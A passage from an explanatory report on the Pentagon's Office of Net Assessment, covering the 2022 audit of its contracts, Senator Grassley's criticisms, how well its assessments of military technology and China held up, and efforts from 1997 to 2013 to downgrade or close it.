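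Lovinger lost his appeal in 2019. An administrative judge found after a closed hearing that he had mishandled secrets, and the Pentagon's appeal board agreed, The Washington Times (2019) reported. His one remaining route was a complaint that Baker had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *DOD Inspector General Opens Probe Into Alleged Retaliation By Obama Holdover* reported that the inspector general had begun investigating. By September 2019 the Pentagon was moving to dismiss him.

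His complaint about the contracts and the case over his clearance were separate matters, though his supporters and opponents both tended to treat them as one dispute. He could have been right about the contracts and still have mishandled secrets, so the judge's decision in the clearance case doesn't show that the contracts were sound. The inspector general later found serious faults in how officials managed contracts, which supports part of his complaint but has no bearing on the clearance case.

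### What the auditors found in 2022

After the Halper review, Baker agreed to tighten procedures, and the office issued new written rules in October 2019. In 2021 the inspector general's auditors examined 23 of the 92 contracts, worth $13.5 million. They chose nine research contracts from before the new rules, ten from after, and all four contracts the Pentagon had awarded by other methods. The sample was not statistical, so the results can't provide an error rate for the other 69.

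The most serious finding was that Office of Net Assessment staff with no written authority approved 118 invoices, worth $9.1 million. Federal rules require a contracting officer either to supervise a contract personally or to appoint a representative in writing, and only that representative may accept the work and approve invoices. Washington Headquarters Services appointed the representative late on all 23 contracts, by an average of 278 days. On some contracts nobody held the authority, and on others the appointed representative let colleagues do the job, which her appointment letter prohibited.

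DoD OIG added another $0.7 million in invoices that had been approved either by officials without supporting documents or by an unidentified person at Washington Headquarters Services, bringing the total to the $9.8 million that Grassley later quoted. Nearly $6 million of that came from a single contract. It was probably not for an ordinary study, because the nine older research contracts in the sample were worth only $3.1 million together. The contract's statement of work was classified, and its contracting officer did not have the clearance to read it.

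The auditors also found that none of the office's 23 files was complete. In one case a contractor presented eight historical examples at a meeting, the office chose four for further research, and nobody kept a record of the decision. Two contracts for security and administrative services, worth $4.1 million, had no plan for measuring performance, so the office could not verify that it had received everything it paid for.

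The new rules helped. Five of the 12 older files lacked documents to support invoices, but none of the 11 newer ones did. Seven of the older files and one of the newer ones lacked signed contracts or amendments. The newer files still lacked a full record of correspondence, partly because contractors often dealt directly with the office's research director.

Baker accepted all three recommendations made to him but disputed much of the account. He wrote that the people approving work were trained and qualified and had repeatedly asked for appointment letters. He said Washington Headquarters Services had told them to carry on in the meantime, and that the research programme would have stopped if they had waited. He also argued that his staff only certified that work had arrived, while Washington Headquarters Services made the payments, and that no rule required them to keep every message. The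 auditors agreed to describe the staff as trained and qualified, but did not accept that training and qualifications replaced written authority. They also refused to change the title of their finding to the milder statement that officials had not always followed policy.

Baker had a good point about Washington Headquarters Services. In July 2021 it had a backlog of 20 requests worth $4.6 million, more than a quarter of the office's annual budget, and its staff had stopped attending the regular meetings meant to prevent such delays. The auditors accepted that the office had not put its own budget at risk. But the office also kept poor records of its own dealings with contractors, which late appointments do not explain.

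### Grassley's wider charges

In *Office of Net Assessment* (2022), a Senate speech given two weeks after the audit, Senator Grassley called the office a "Pentagon slush fund for irrelevant and political research projects" and said it had no clue what it was paying for. The auditors were much less critical. When they wrote that staff had approved invoices "inappropriately", they mostly meant that the wrong person had signed. They did not report fraud or show that the office had received nothing for $9.8 million.

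Grassley also called Baker's assurance that staff checked every study against the statement of work "absolutely false". Staff had admitted in 2019 that they did not do these checks. But Baker gave his assurance in February 2020, after the new rules, and the auditors found that staff had since begun to document their reviews.

His most damaging claim was that the office had produced no net assessment since 2007. The Washington Times (2020) traces this to Baker's own testimony at an administrative hearing. The audit's background section, however, describes highly classified net assessments, which can take several years, as one of the office's products, though the auditors did not report how many the office had produced. Grassley's letter to the inspector general refers to a "formal" net assessment, so Baker may have been using a narrow definition, but the public evidence does not settle this.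 The inspector general separately evaluated whether the office had procedures for carrying out its assessment mission, and released a redacted copy of that evaluation in 2024.

Grassley also complained that the Pentagon had changed the rules after he began asking questions. He wrote that in April 2020 officials removed the word "shall" from the passage in the office's directive that required it to produce net assessments. That June he proposed an amendment to cut the office's budget to $10 million a year and require an annual assessment, but it failed, and the office had $17 million in fiscal 2021. A later amendment, which would have made Congress's auditors work out how much of the money went on net assessment, also failed. In February 2025 he repeated the charges to Hegseth, who ordered the office closed five weeks later.

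His examples of irrelevant research include a 2009 workshop report by Long Term Strategy Group on Americans as a "warlike people", which attributed American belligerence partly to Scotch-Irish culture, and a paper on movement and decision-making that dealt largely with Vladimir Putin's neurological development and whether he might have Asperger's syndrome. Both subjects have some connection to net assessment, because an assessor needs to know how each side is likely to react to a threat, but they are easy to ridicule. The papers' conclusions also may not be reliable, and a diagnosis of a foreign leader from the way he moves is weak evidence for military planning.

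Defenders of such spending can reply that speculative research often fails and that nobody can pick out the useful studies in advance. If one study in twenty changes how a defense secretary sees a rival, it may justify the cost of the other nineteen. Critics who quote only the strangest titles judge the office by its failures. But its supporters would need to identify the successes and show what they changed, and outsiders can't check such claims because the office kept too few records and classified too many of them.

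## The Office of Net Assessment's record on new military technology

Admirers of the Office of Net Assessment believe its staff recognised new kinds of warfare before most of Washington did. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Yang Zi's commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, credits the office with a part in the revolution in military affairs, the Air-Sea Battle concept and the American response to China's rise. Yang Zi does not test any of these claims.

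A fair test of each idea would check whether the office wrote it down before the event, whether it was specific enough for events to prove it wrong, whether other people were saying the same thing at the time, and whether anyone in authority made a different decision because of it. The last point matters most for an office whose only job is to inform the people who decide.

Some defenders would object to judging the office by its predictions. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019), Marshall thought predictions were a dangerous foundation for national security policy. Diagnosing a trend is different from forecasting an outcome. But the office's admirers also praise it for predicting China's rise, so they can't excuse its wrong predictions by saying it was only diagnosing trends.

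Outsiders can read very little of the evidence. In *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), the political scientist Michael Desch wrote that the office had produced roughly 25 net assessments in four decades, of which the Pentagon had declassified one. Marshall called that one, on the revolution in military affairs, untypical because it had very little to do with classified information and drew on many discussion panels instead of a single analyst or a small group.

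Most of the detailed praise comes from people who worked for Marshall. James Hasík, who questioned some of them for the Atlantic Council's *Eight Rules to Guide the Search for the Next Director*, found that they discussed the office only "off the record, with circumspection, and in tones of reverence". According to Desch, Krepinevich's former think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, received almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40 per cent of its budget. The center therefore had a financial interest in the office's reputation, though its studies are still among the best sources on the 1992 assessment.

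### The revolution in military affairs

A *revolution in military affairs* happens when armed forces become far more effective by combining new technology with new ways of fighting and new organisations. American officials took the idea from Soviet officers, who also called it a military-technical revolution. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* summarises the Soviet hypothesis that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would together change the conduct of war.

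Soviet writers used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system in which sensors find a target far behind the front, a command network passes on its position, and a long-range weapon hits it before it can move. An army that linked these parts well enough could destroy tank columns before they reached the battlefield, without using nuclear weapons.

In the foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published version of the 1992 assessment, Marshall traces the work to Soviet writings that his staff noticed in the mid-to-late 1970s. The United States was building the new weapons, but Soviet theorists were thinking more about their long-term consequences. The Soviets seemed very worried, so the office concluded that further American investment in such weapons would be useful because it would worry them more. Marshall and Loftus had reasoned similarly about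 Soviet air defenses.

In the mid-1980s Marshall and the RAND economist Charles Wolf chaired a working group of the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, which reported in 1988. The group looked twenty years ahead and singled out three likely changes for military planners, one of which was a period of major change in warfare. Krepinevich claims in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, his 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the office brought the commission together. Marshall gives the office less credit, saying that Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter led the commission.

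Krepinevich joined the office around 1990. On 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, he and Marshall discussed how they would recognise a new "blitzkrieg". Marshall had noticed that such changes usually took military organisations by surprise. He formally began the assessment that August, although he was not sure that anyone could do it.

In an assessment finished in July 1992, Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution as requiring four elements: new technology, new military systems built from it, new operational concepts and changed organisations. His main example was the Second World War. Several countries had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany was far better than France, Britain or the Soviet Union at reorganising its army around them, and it dominated land warfare from 1939 to 1942. At sea, both the United States and Japan understood the potential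 of aircraft carriers, so neither gained a similar dominance.

He thought that forces might become ten or more times as capable as those of the previous ten to twenty years. The change could still take decades, because a revolution was defined by its size rather than its speed. Armies had needed a generation to go from the trenches of the First World War to mobile warfare, and roughly 10 to 15 years to develop nuclear weapons and a doctrine for using them. He also expected later revolutions to come closer together, because technology was advancing faster, and warned that weapons would become obsolete sooner.

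Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) ended with four management questions for senior officials: how to identify useful innovations, how to encourage them, how the Pentagon should change its purchasing, and what role allies should play. In his covering memo, Marshall urged the recipient to read the four pages on these questions and asked for a meeting about them. He later suggested possible answers, such as war games set in the future, experimental units, new career paths for innovative officers, and small purchases of equipment for trials.

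The assessment does only moderately well on the four tests. It came out more than a year after the Gulf War, and by then television viewers had watched guided bombs hit buildings. The working group's finding is better evidence of foresight because it came before the war. Krepinevich was also vague about timing, writing that the leading powers would exploit the new technology "sooner or later". His claim about organisations was more useful, because a reader could check whether a force that bought the equipment but kept its old structure fell behind.

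The idea was not original either. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the term to Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, in 1982. According to the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, another author was privately circulating a paper on the same revolution, subtitled "Another View", by September 1992. Marshall and Krepinevich deserve credit for taking Soviet writing seriously and turning it into questions for American officials.

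### What the armed services did with it

Krepinevich recalled that reviews of the assessment were generally favourable, which surprised its authors because the assessment implied fundamental reforms of the services. The reviews may have been favourable because it did not name a ship or aircraft to cancel, so every service could agree that warfare was changing and assume that its own programmes were the answer.

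The office then spread the idea through outside meetings and publications. Krepinevich completed a longer assessment in July 1993. In April 1994 the Army War College devoted its annual strategy conference to the subject, and the Strategic Studies Institute published papers from it. The office had helped scholars present at least two of these papers. FitzSimonds, a naval intelligence officer on Marshall's staff, wrote about the difficulties the revolution would bring (FitzSimonds 1995).

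The name also changed from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs", mainly because some people had come to treat it as a matter of technology alone. The assessment's introduction had warned against that mistake, so many of the people using the phrase had evidently missed the main argument.

Precision strike did become a standard part of American warfare, and Krepinevich writes that it has since defined almost all US campaigns. But by Marshall's own account, American engineers were already laying the groundwork in the 1970s, so the assessment can't be the reason the United States had the weapons. Its distinctive advice was about careers, experimental units and purchasing, and there is much less evidence that the services followed it. In 2002 Marshall wrote that the four management questions should still interest senior officials, which suggests that they had not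 been settled after ten years.

The idea had its greatest political influence under Rumsfeld. Desch found only two references to Marshall in the memoirs of the defense secretaries he served, and only Rumsfeld's was warm. Desch considers this a mixed blessing. Marshall's ideas encouraged Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, which Desch finds hard to separate from the failed occupation of Iraq. The link is plausible but explains only part of the failure. American forces defeated the Iraqi army within weeks, as one would expect from the idea, and the later failures had many causes, including decisions about how to govern the country. According to his biographers, Marshall had doubts about the war plans.

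Few other decisions can be traced to the office. According to Defense One (2019), its products gave no clear guidelines for immediate action. Even in their admiring biography of Marshall, Krepinevich and Watts write that he "did not go out of his way to allay mistrust" and that his influence suffered (quoted in *The Last Warrior*, a review reposted by Strategic Study India, 2015). The reviewer asked whose fault that was, if Marshall had deliberately insulated himself from the policy process.

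### China's missiles and Air-Sea Battle

The United States could not expect to remain the only country with precise long-range weapons. If China acquired them, it could threaten the airfields, ports and aircraft carriers from which American forces would have to fight in the western Pacific. *Anti-access* weapons, such as long-range missiles and submarines, are meant to keep an enemy's forces out of a region. Krepinevich credits the office with urging officials to prepare for rivals with anti-access weapons decades before China had many of them.

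In The American Interest's *The Exit Interview* (2015), Marshall recalled trying to persuade Iklé in 1987 or 1988 that the Russians "were really finished" and that China might be the next concern. He had Wolf's economic projections, which showed China growing substantially. He assumed that the Chinese government would spend part of the extra income on its armed forces and would not be tied to old equipment, because they were starting from a low base. Around 1994 the office had researchers read several countries' military journals to see who else was thinking about the revolution. They found that Chinese officers were writing about it a great deal, and that only the Chinese stated an ambition to match or surpass the Americans by the middle of this century.

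The journal study is good evidence because it recorded what the rival's officers were writing rather than what Americans assumed they thought. It also shows the office reusing a method that had worked with Soviet publications. The conversation with Iklé is weaker evidence because Marshall described it more than 25 years later, when the outcome was known.

Desch accepts that China's rise became the main strategic challenge for the United States but gives Marshall less credit for noticing, since plenty of other strategists reached the same conclusion independently. Desch also argues that China's approach was the "asymmetric warfare" that weaker powers have always used against stronger ones, rather than the mature revolution that Marshall had envisioned. This is partly a dispute about labels, because a network of sensors and long-range missiles is close to what Soviet writers had described,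 even if the weaker side is using it.

Chinese officers had also been reading Marshall. General Chen Zhou, the main author of four Chinese defense white papers, said that he and his colleagues had studied the revolution in military affairs exhaustively and considered Marshall a hero. "We translated every word he wrote," he told an interviewer. The office may therefore have helped bring about the change that its admirers credit it with foreseeing. Nobody can say by how much, and the Gulf War alone would have given Chinese planners enough reason to want precision weapons.

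Between the early 1990s and 2010 the office sponsored planning exercises about China. According to Krepinevich's *Foreign Affairs* article, these exercises revealed that the US military had no concept for defending its allies against Chinese aggression. In 2010 the Air Force and Navy responded by setting up an office for Air-Sea Battle, a plan to use aircraft, ships and submarines together against an anti-access network. Shooting down missiles one by one would be expensive, so American forces would also attack the network's radars, command links and launchers.

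The main objection was that many of those targets would be on the Chinese mainland. Chinese leaders might read an attack on their radars and missile units as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, and could feel pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. Critics also suspected that the concept suited the two services that buy the most expensive ships and aircraft. Supporters replied that China would be less likely to start a war if its leaders expected the United States to fight through their defenses, and that Chinese launchers could keep firing if they were safe from attack. Both sides were guessing how Chinese leaders would behave, because no such war had been fought.

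This case passes the decision test better than most, because two services created a new organisation. But Krepinevich says rivalry between the services then obstructed the effort. He gives more credit to a later concept, Archipelagic Defense, which would use American and allied forces along the island chain from Japan through the Philippines to Indonesia and Singapore. He believes it has significantly influenced Japanese planning. He may be right, but he has promoted the concept himself, so confirmation from Japanese planners would be stronger evidence.

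The most impressive recent case is a 2016 study of how the United States would manage in a long war with China or Russia. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter was surprised that the office wanted to spend time on it but allowed it. The staff called for large munitions stockpiles and stronger missile and air defenses in eastern Europe, and warned of shortages of rare-earth metals and skilled workers. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine six years later exposed several of these problems. The study was early and specific, at least as Krepinevich describes it, but it evidently changed little, because he complains that officials did not heed it.

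### Long-range calls that events can now check

The working group's twenty-year projections were right about warfare. By 2008 the United States had fought in the Gulf, the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq, and relied more heavily on precision weapons each time. Wolf's projection of strong Chinese growth also held up well. In 2010 China overtook Japan to become the world's second-largest economy.

The office's record on the Soviet Union is less consistent. According to Desch, Marshall described the arms competition in 1972 as "for planning purposes, endless". It ended 19 years later. A planner can reasonably assume that a contest will continue without believing it, but this assumption proved wrong. If Marshall concluded in 1987 that the Soviets were finished, his office's main work was slow to reflect it. Krepinevich recalls that Soviet-oriented assessments had dominated that work since 1973,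 and that Marshall announced a different kind in August 1991, less than five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

Marshall also wrote, in his 2002 foreword to Krepinevich, that armed forces had yet to exploit information technology fully and that the next wave of change was coming from the biological and human sciences. *The Marshall Plan* (McGray 2003) describes him as foreseeing robots on the battlefield and soldiers who took performance-enhancing pills. The forecast about robots has held up better, since cheap drones have changed the war in Ukraine and nothing from biology has yet had a comparable effect on how armies fight. Marshall gave no date, so supporters can say that the biological change is still coming.

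In his last public forecasts, made soon after he retired, Marshall cited the economist Michael Pettis and told The American Interest that Chinese economic growth would have to fall to between 3 and 4 per cent a year. Official growth stayed at about 6 per cent or more until the pandemic, though Pettis had argued that official figures counted wasteful investment at full value. Marshall also said that China's military budget could not keep rising by 10 or 12 per cent a year, and officially announced increases did fall to around 7 or 8 per cent.

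### Terrorism and insurgency

Desch argues that Marshall's preoccupation with China and the revolution in military affairs led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 1992 assessment fits this criticism, since Krepinevich examined ten kinds of military operation, from space control to strategic strikes, and gave about one page to unconventional warfare, which he put last. In 1999 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Strategy for Staying Ahead*, which the Pentagon has since released, still described the future as a set of emerging areas of military competition in which the United States had to preserve its dominance.

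The office has a partial excuse, because its method compares large rivals over long periods, and a terrorist network has no fleet or defense budget to compare. Finding the plotters was also the job of other agencies. But other long-range analysts did see the danger. The Hart-Rudman Commission, a government panel on national security in the coming century, warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil.

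The defense is weaker for insurgency, which American ground forces fought for years in Iraq and Afghanistan. Net assessors are supposed to look for asymmetries. The most obvious one in the 1990s was that nobody could beat the United States in open battle, so an opponent who understood this would avoid fighting that way. The office's own method should have led its staff to ask what such an opponent would do instead, and how well American forces would cope. Marshall came close to admitting a related fault in 2015, when he told The American Interest that not studying other peoples and groups more was "one of our major failures".

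### The charge of inflating threats

In an old Pentagon joke, Marshall's unit was the "Office of Threat Inflation". The Washington Post repeated the joke in August 2012, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hear No Evil*, which defended Marshall. Criticism grew again when he announced his retirement. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, described Marshall's lasting influence on the Pentagon's thinking as a "Force Ghost", alluding to his *Star Wars* nickname, Yoda. Hasík, who reported this in the Atlantic Council piece, understood Lewis to mean that the influence was harmful. Other critics called Marshall irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his influence was harmful.

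Desch made the more detailed case in The National Interest, writing that Marshall consistently pushed his insights to their most hawkish extremes. Marshall favoured preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. He also contributed to Team B, an exercise in which hard-line outsiders reviewed the CIA's intelligence on the Soviet Union and reached much gloomier conclusions than the agency had. He took Soviet officers' writing about new technology as a sign that the Soviet Union was catching up "across the board", but it turned out to be falling behind.

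Marshall's defenders reply that he often found rivals weaker than they looked. His estimate of the Soviet defense burden pointed to an economy under strain, and interviews he sponsored with Soviet émigrés revealed deep ethnic divisions in the Red Army. He told The American Interest that the office "was never alarmist about China", and said he belonged to the "let's-not-panic school". The Washington Examiner quotes a specialist on the Russian military who argued that Robert Gates, who was defense secretary from 2006 to 2011 and wrote the foreword to Marshall's biography, would have complained if Marshall had manoeuvred around his superiors.

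Desch responds by asking why Marshall pressed so urgently for an arms race against the Soviet Union if he knew it was in trouble. Krepinevich explains that a weak Soviet economy meant time was on America's side, so Washington could keep competing and did not need to negotiate from weakness. This is coherent, but it makes a rival's weakness a reason to arm, just as its strength would be. Accurate reports of Soviet weakness therefore don't rule out bias in the office. An assessment that gave a defense secretary reason to compete less would be better evidence of impartiality, but outsiders have yet to see one.

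Readers can easily misjudge such work, as newspapers did with a report on abrupt climate change that Marshall commissioned in 2003 from the futurists Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall. It described European cities under water and a Siberian climate in Britain by 2020, and newspapers treated this as the Pentagon's prediction. Schwartz and Randall had labelled it a scenario in the title, so the mild British winters since then do not make it a failed forecast. It deserves criticism only if they chose an extreme case to frighten readers rather than to test plans.

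### What the public knows about the office's work on AI

Very little of the office's work on AI is public. Marshall was thinking about battlefield robots by 2003, but he named biology as the next big source of change. In the 2015 interview, Adam Garfinkle, the magazine's editor, asked him what people in twenty or thirty years would think his generation had been foolish not to realise. Marshall talked about mistaken worries over oil, cropland and copper. He did not mention AI at any point in the interview, though one interview can't show what his staff were studying.

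There are more signs of interest under Baker, when the office invited research proposals on "machine intelligence". A biography of Baker from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, refers to "his assessments on artificial intelligence", so the office did work on the subject. *Jim Baker*, a biographical page from UC San Diego, credits his long-range assessments in general with informing decisions by the defense secretary, the joint chiefs and other cabinet officers. Such biographies are written to flatter, and neither is a substitute for the assessments, which are still not public.

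RSIS adds that the office supported the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's effort in the mid-2010s to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. AI was central to that effort. The clearest public evidence of this is a January 2017 report on AI and AGI that the JASON panel of scientists, a separate group, wrote for the Defense Department. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the panel reported that officials saw AI as the strategy's key enabling technology. The office's support for the strategy does not show what Baker's staff thought AI would do to the military balance, or whether they considered AGI at all.

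Baker has been more open since leaving. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, to lead work on how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He told Defense One (2026) that AI was a "civilizational" challenge and that the United States had "a tight time window to adapt". He expressed these views as a new Anthropic employee, and they may differ from what he told defense secretaries between 2015 and 2025.

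Other public evidence of Baker's thinking concerns China. The Washington Times (2021) reports that in a private talk in July 2017 he told a Japanese and American audience that the United States and its allies still had the military advantage, but that American elites might not understand the danger from China. According to 19FortyFive, some critics say the office had "lost its way in the past decade or more". While the office's AI assessments stay secret, outsiders can't use them to support or rebut that criticism.

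### The cases side by side

| Case | Written down beforehand? | Specific? | Did others say it too? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution in military affairs | Yes in the 1988 work; the full assessment followed the Gulf War | Clear about organisations, vague about dates | Yes, Soviet officers said it first | It influenced Rumsfeld; little sign of the career and purchasing reforms |
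| China as the next rival | Journal study around 1994; the earlier warning rests on Marshall's memory | Broadly | Yes | Slowly |
| Anti-access weapons and Air-Sea Battle | Yes, by Krepinevich's account | Yes | Yes | Two services set up an office in 2010, then rivalry obstructed it |
| Long war with a major power (2016) | Yes, by Krepinevich's account | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Biology as the next wave (2002) | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
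| Terrorism and insurgency | About one page in the 1992 assessment | No | Yes, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of attacks | No sign of it |
| AI | Assessments exist but are not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

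## Attempts to downgrade or close the Office of Net Assessment, 1973–2024

The Office of Net Assessment did well when the secretary of defense wanted its assessments. It was in danger when he had little interest in them and was also trying to shrink his headquarters. The formal reporting line mattered less than the office's defenders often claimed, because a secretary who wanted to hear from Marshall could call him regardless of whom Marshall reported to.

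### From the White House to the Pentagon

Marshall first wrote net assessments for Kissinger, as head of the net assessment group on the National Security Council staff. He did not expect the job to last. According to Carafano (2013), in *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains*, he took an apartment at the Watergate and rented the furniture. After Kissinger and Schlesinger reached their agreement in 1973, Marshall moved the work to the Pentagon. Schlesinger knew him from RAND and wanted the office, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Marshall created it at Schlesinger's direction.

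Sources differ on how long Marshall was director. The Department of Defense Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* lists him in the post from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, a little over 41 years. Defense One's *The Brain of the Pentagon* (2019), among other sources, gives 42 years, which is right only if it includes some of his time at the White House.

Marshall's alarming early findings about the Soviet threat helped Secretary Schlesinger press Congress for more money, according to *Quiet Transformation* (Maddrell, 2003), a paper by a Navy commander at the National War College.

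The Historical Office describes the director's post, from its creation, as that of a principal staff assistant, which implies direct access to the secretary. It gives no dates for later changes in the reporting line, but there must have been at least one by 1997, when an organisation chart in Cohen's *Defense Reform Initiative* report showed the director reporting to the under secretary of defense for policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senior HASC Official Pushes Back on Office of Net Assessment Moves* was therefore wrong, at least formally, to state in 2013 that Marshall had reported directly to the secretary since 1973.

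Marshall's influence varied with the secretary of defense. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy* (Skypek 2007), a thesis based partly on interviews with former senior officials, concludes that it was greatest under Donald Rumsfeld and Harold Brown and least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen. Maddrell, who interviewed senior members of the office's staff, gives a similar list and adds Dick Cheney to the secretaries who made good use of Marshall.

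Like Cohen, Weinberger preferred other sources of strategic advice. But he ran the Pentagon from 1981 to 1987, when its budget was growing fast, so unlike Cohen he had little reason to look for a dozen jobs to cut.

### Cohen's plan of 1997

Cohen, a former Republican senator, became President Clinton's defense secretary in January 1997. That November he published a plan to make the Pentagon as lean as an American corporation. The plan would cut the staff of his own office and its associated activities by a third from their 1996 level over 18 months, and move people who ran programmes rather than made policy out of the office. Marshall's staff would go to the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school for senior officers and officials.

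Cohen's report argued that the university was a suitable home because it already had an institute for strategic research. The director would report to the university's president but keep "a great deal of professional and technical independence". He would take assignments from the under secretary for policy and could still work directly with officials in the secretary's office.

The move would have been a modest demotion on the organization chart, since Marshall already reported to the under secretary. But it would have taken him out of the Pentagon and put him under a university president, normally a serving general or admiral. A civilian whose findings might embarrass the Army or Navy would have depended on a career officer from one of the services.

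The plan would have saved very little. Cohen counted about 3,000 people in the secretary's office, so moving a dozen assessors would have cut its staff by only 0.4 per cent, and the university would still have had to pay their salaries. The transfer was also hard to reconcile with another of the report's aims, to strengthen the secretary's staff in long-term strategic planning. Cohen classed the office among those whose work was mainly operations and programme management, which fairly described its research contracts but not its assessments.

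The plan met immediate opposition. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, called it a disastrous mistake, according to *A Net Loss* (1997), an angry Washington Examiner editorial written before the matter was settled. Senators Dan Coats, Charles Robb and Rick Santorum joined him in warning Cohen that he would lose the "bold, innovative, and controversial thinking" that earlier secretaries had relied on. Paul Wolfowitz, a former under secretary for policy, also sided with Marshall.

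The editorial blamed John Hamre, the deputy secretary and a former budget official, and suggested he wanted nobody in the building to challenge conventional wisdom. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that Hamre and Secretary Cohen had promised to remove a third of the staff, and Cohen would have lost little by sending the office elsewhere because he rarely consulted Marshall.

Some of Marshall's defenders exaggerated. In a statement reproduced by SourceWatch, Gary Schmitt of the Project for the New American Century, a hawkish Washington group, claimed that every secretary for 25 years had kept Marshall close, but Weinberger had not. On the left, The Nation's *The Man From ONA* took the episode as a sign of Marshall's "pivotal position in the military gravy train". On this view, people defended him because his warnings about future threats helped to sell weapons. Some of his supporters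 did favour higher military spending, but they could still have sincerely valued his work.

Members of the House also wanted the office to do more. According to Maddrell, the House National Security Committee authorised $10 million in 1997 for a new Concept Development Center under Marshall. The committee hoped the Center would produce new ideas about warfare, as RAND had in the early 1950s.

Maddrell writes that Cohen did place the office under the university, and that in September 2000 he further reduced its influence by revising a Pentagon directive. An account in Foreign Policy magazine contradicts her on the transfer. If Cohen did move the office, it was back by 2003, when, according to Maddrell, its director reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. By then a new secretary had put Marshall in a much stronger position than he had held before Cohen's plan.

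### Rumsfeld's review of 2001

Rumsfeld knew the office from his first term as secretary, from 1975 to 1977. He returned in January 2001 under President George W. Bush, who had promised a thorough review of defense strategy. Rumsfeld initially proposed that Marshall do the core study. The Pentagon was also preparing its Quadrennial Defense Review, which Congress required every four years to examine strategy and forces. The previous secretary had largely ignored Marshall, but he now had a chance to influence what the armed services would buy.

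The services reacted badly. Maddrell suggests that their leaders were alarmed partly because they had largely been able to ignore Marshall during the Clinton years. They believed Marshall thought the services were preparing for the wrong theatres of war. They also knew that his view of the future was not built around the Navy's twelve aircraft carrier groups, the Air Force's F-22 fighter or the Army's Abrams tank.

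Much of the argument took place in the press. Somebody leaked an account of a meeting at which the service chiefs complained that they had had no chance to contribute to Marshall's assessment or review it. Rumsfeld retorted that none of them had asked for a copy. A senior Marine general undercut the chiefs by saying he had discussed strategy with Marshall several times. After reports that Marshall favoured buying more B-2 stealth bombers, General John Jumper of the Air Force replied that his service already had "pretty much the right mix" of aircraft. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought the office had overstated the threat from China.

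Rumsfeld eventually played down the study's importance. On 5 July a Pentagon spokesman, Rear Admiral Craig Quigley, told journalists that the top-secret strategy study they had reported on had never existed. He acknowledged that Marshall's assessment would rank near the top of the work done for the secretary.

Neither the Quadrennial Defense Review nor the administration's National Security Strategy visibly credited Marshall. Maddrell nevertheless finds his thinking in both, because they favoured building forces with flexible capabilities over preparing for one named threat. She thinks his opponents cared more about keeping his name off the final product than about keeping his ideas out of it. Her evidence is mostly that official policy resembled studies the office had sponsored, but many other people in Washington also favoured flexible forces. Skypek claims only that parts of the office's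 work "paralleled" the 2001 review.

According to Defense One, the office flourished partly because it threatened no one. Its staff told Maddrell that they kept a polite distance from the rest of the department so that nobody would think they were promoting particular weapons. Rumsfeld made that distance impossible to keep when he proposed to act on Marshall's opinions, which gave every service with a programme at risk a reason to oppose him. A patron therefore gives an office influence but also creates opponents, who usually remain in the department after the patron leaves.

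Rumsfeld left in December 2006. His successor, Robert Gates, proposed cutting the office's research budget in 2011, according to Carafano.

### Hagel's cuts of 2013

Chuck Hagel became secretary in February 2013, as automatic budget cuts known as sequestration were taking effect. He ordered the department's major headquarters to reduce their budgets by 20 per cent and began with his own office. The Department of Defense's *Office of the Secretary of Defense Organizational Review*, a fact sheet released that December, promised savings of at least $1 billion over five years and a staff of fewer than 2,200 by fiscal 2019.

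This time some officials considered closing the office outright, according to a USA Today report quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013). Members of Congress heard about it before any announcement. On 10 October four members of the House wrote to Hagel that it would be "a serious error to further consider its abolition", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open*. They were Republicans Randy Forbes and Rob Wittman of Virginia, and Democrats Joe Courtney of Connecticut and Colleen Hanabusa of Hawaii. All three states have large naval bases or shipyards, which may have made their representatives more receptive to an office whose analysts worried about Chinese sea power.

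On 4 December Hagel announced that the office would remain a distinct unit but report to him through the under secretary for policy. The aim stated in the fact sheet was to help the office's long-range comparisons influence strategy at all levels of the department. James Miller, the under secretary, said that Hagel wanted to make better use of Marshall's expertise and that the office would "retain an independent voice", according to DVIDS, the military's news service.

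Federal News Network called the decision good news for supporters who had feared that the office would disappear. Forbes still objected to the move, which he called "truly foolish," and said that it would compromise the office's independence and expose it to political pressure.

Hagel had a reasonable argument, since an assessment that only one or two people read cannot do much for the hundreds of officials who write strategy and budgets, and the policy staff were an obvious audience. But the under secretary for policy helps write the strategy that a net assessment may show to be mistaken, and he could now delay or soften that finding before the secretary saw it. The fact sheet does not cover what would happen if he disagreed with the director. How much the new arrangement mattered again depended on the secretary, who could have invited Marshall to brief him alone. Marshall had held the same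 place on the organization chart in 1997.

### Baker takes over

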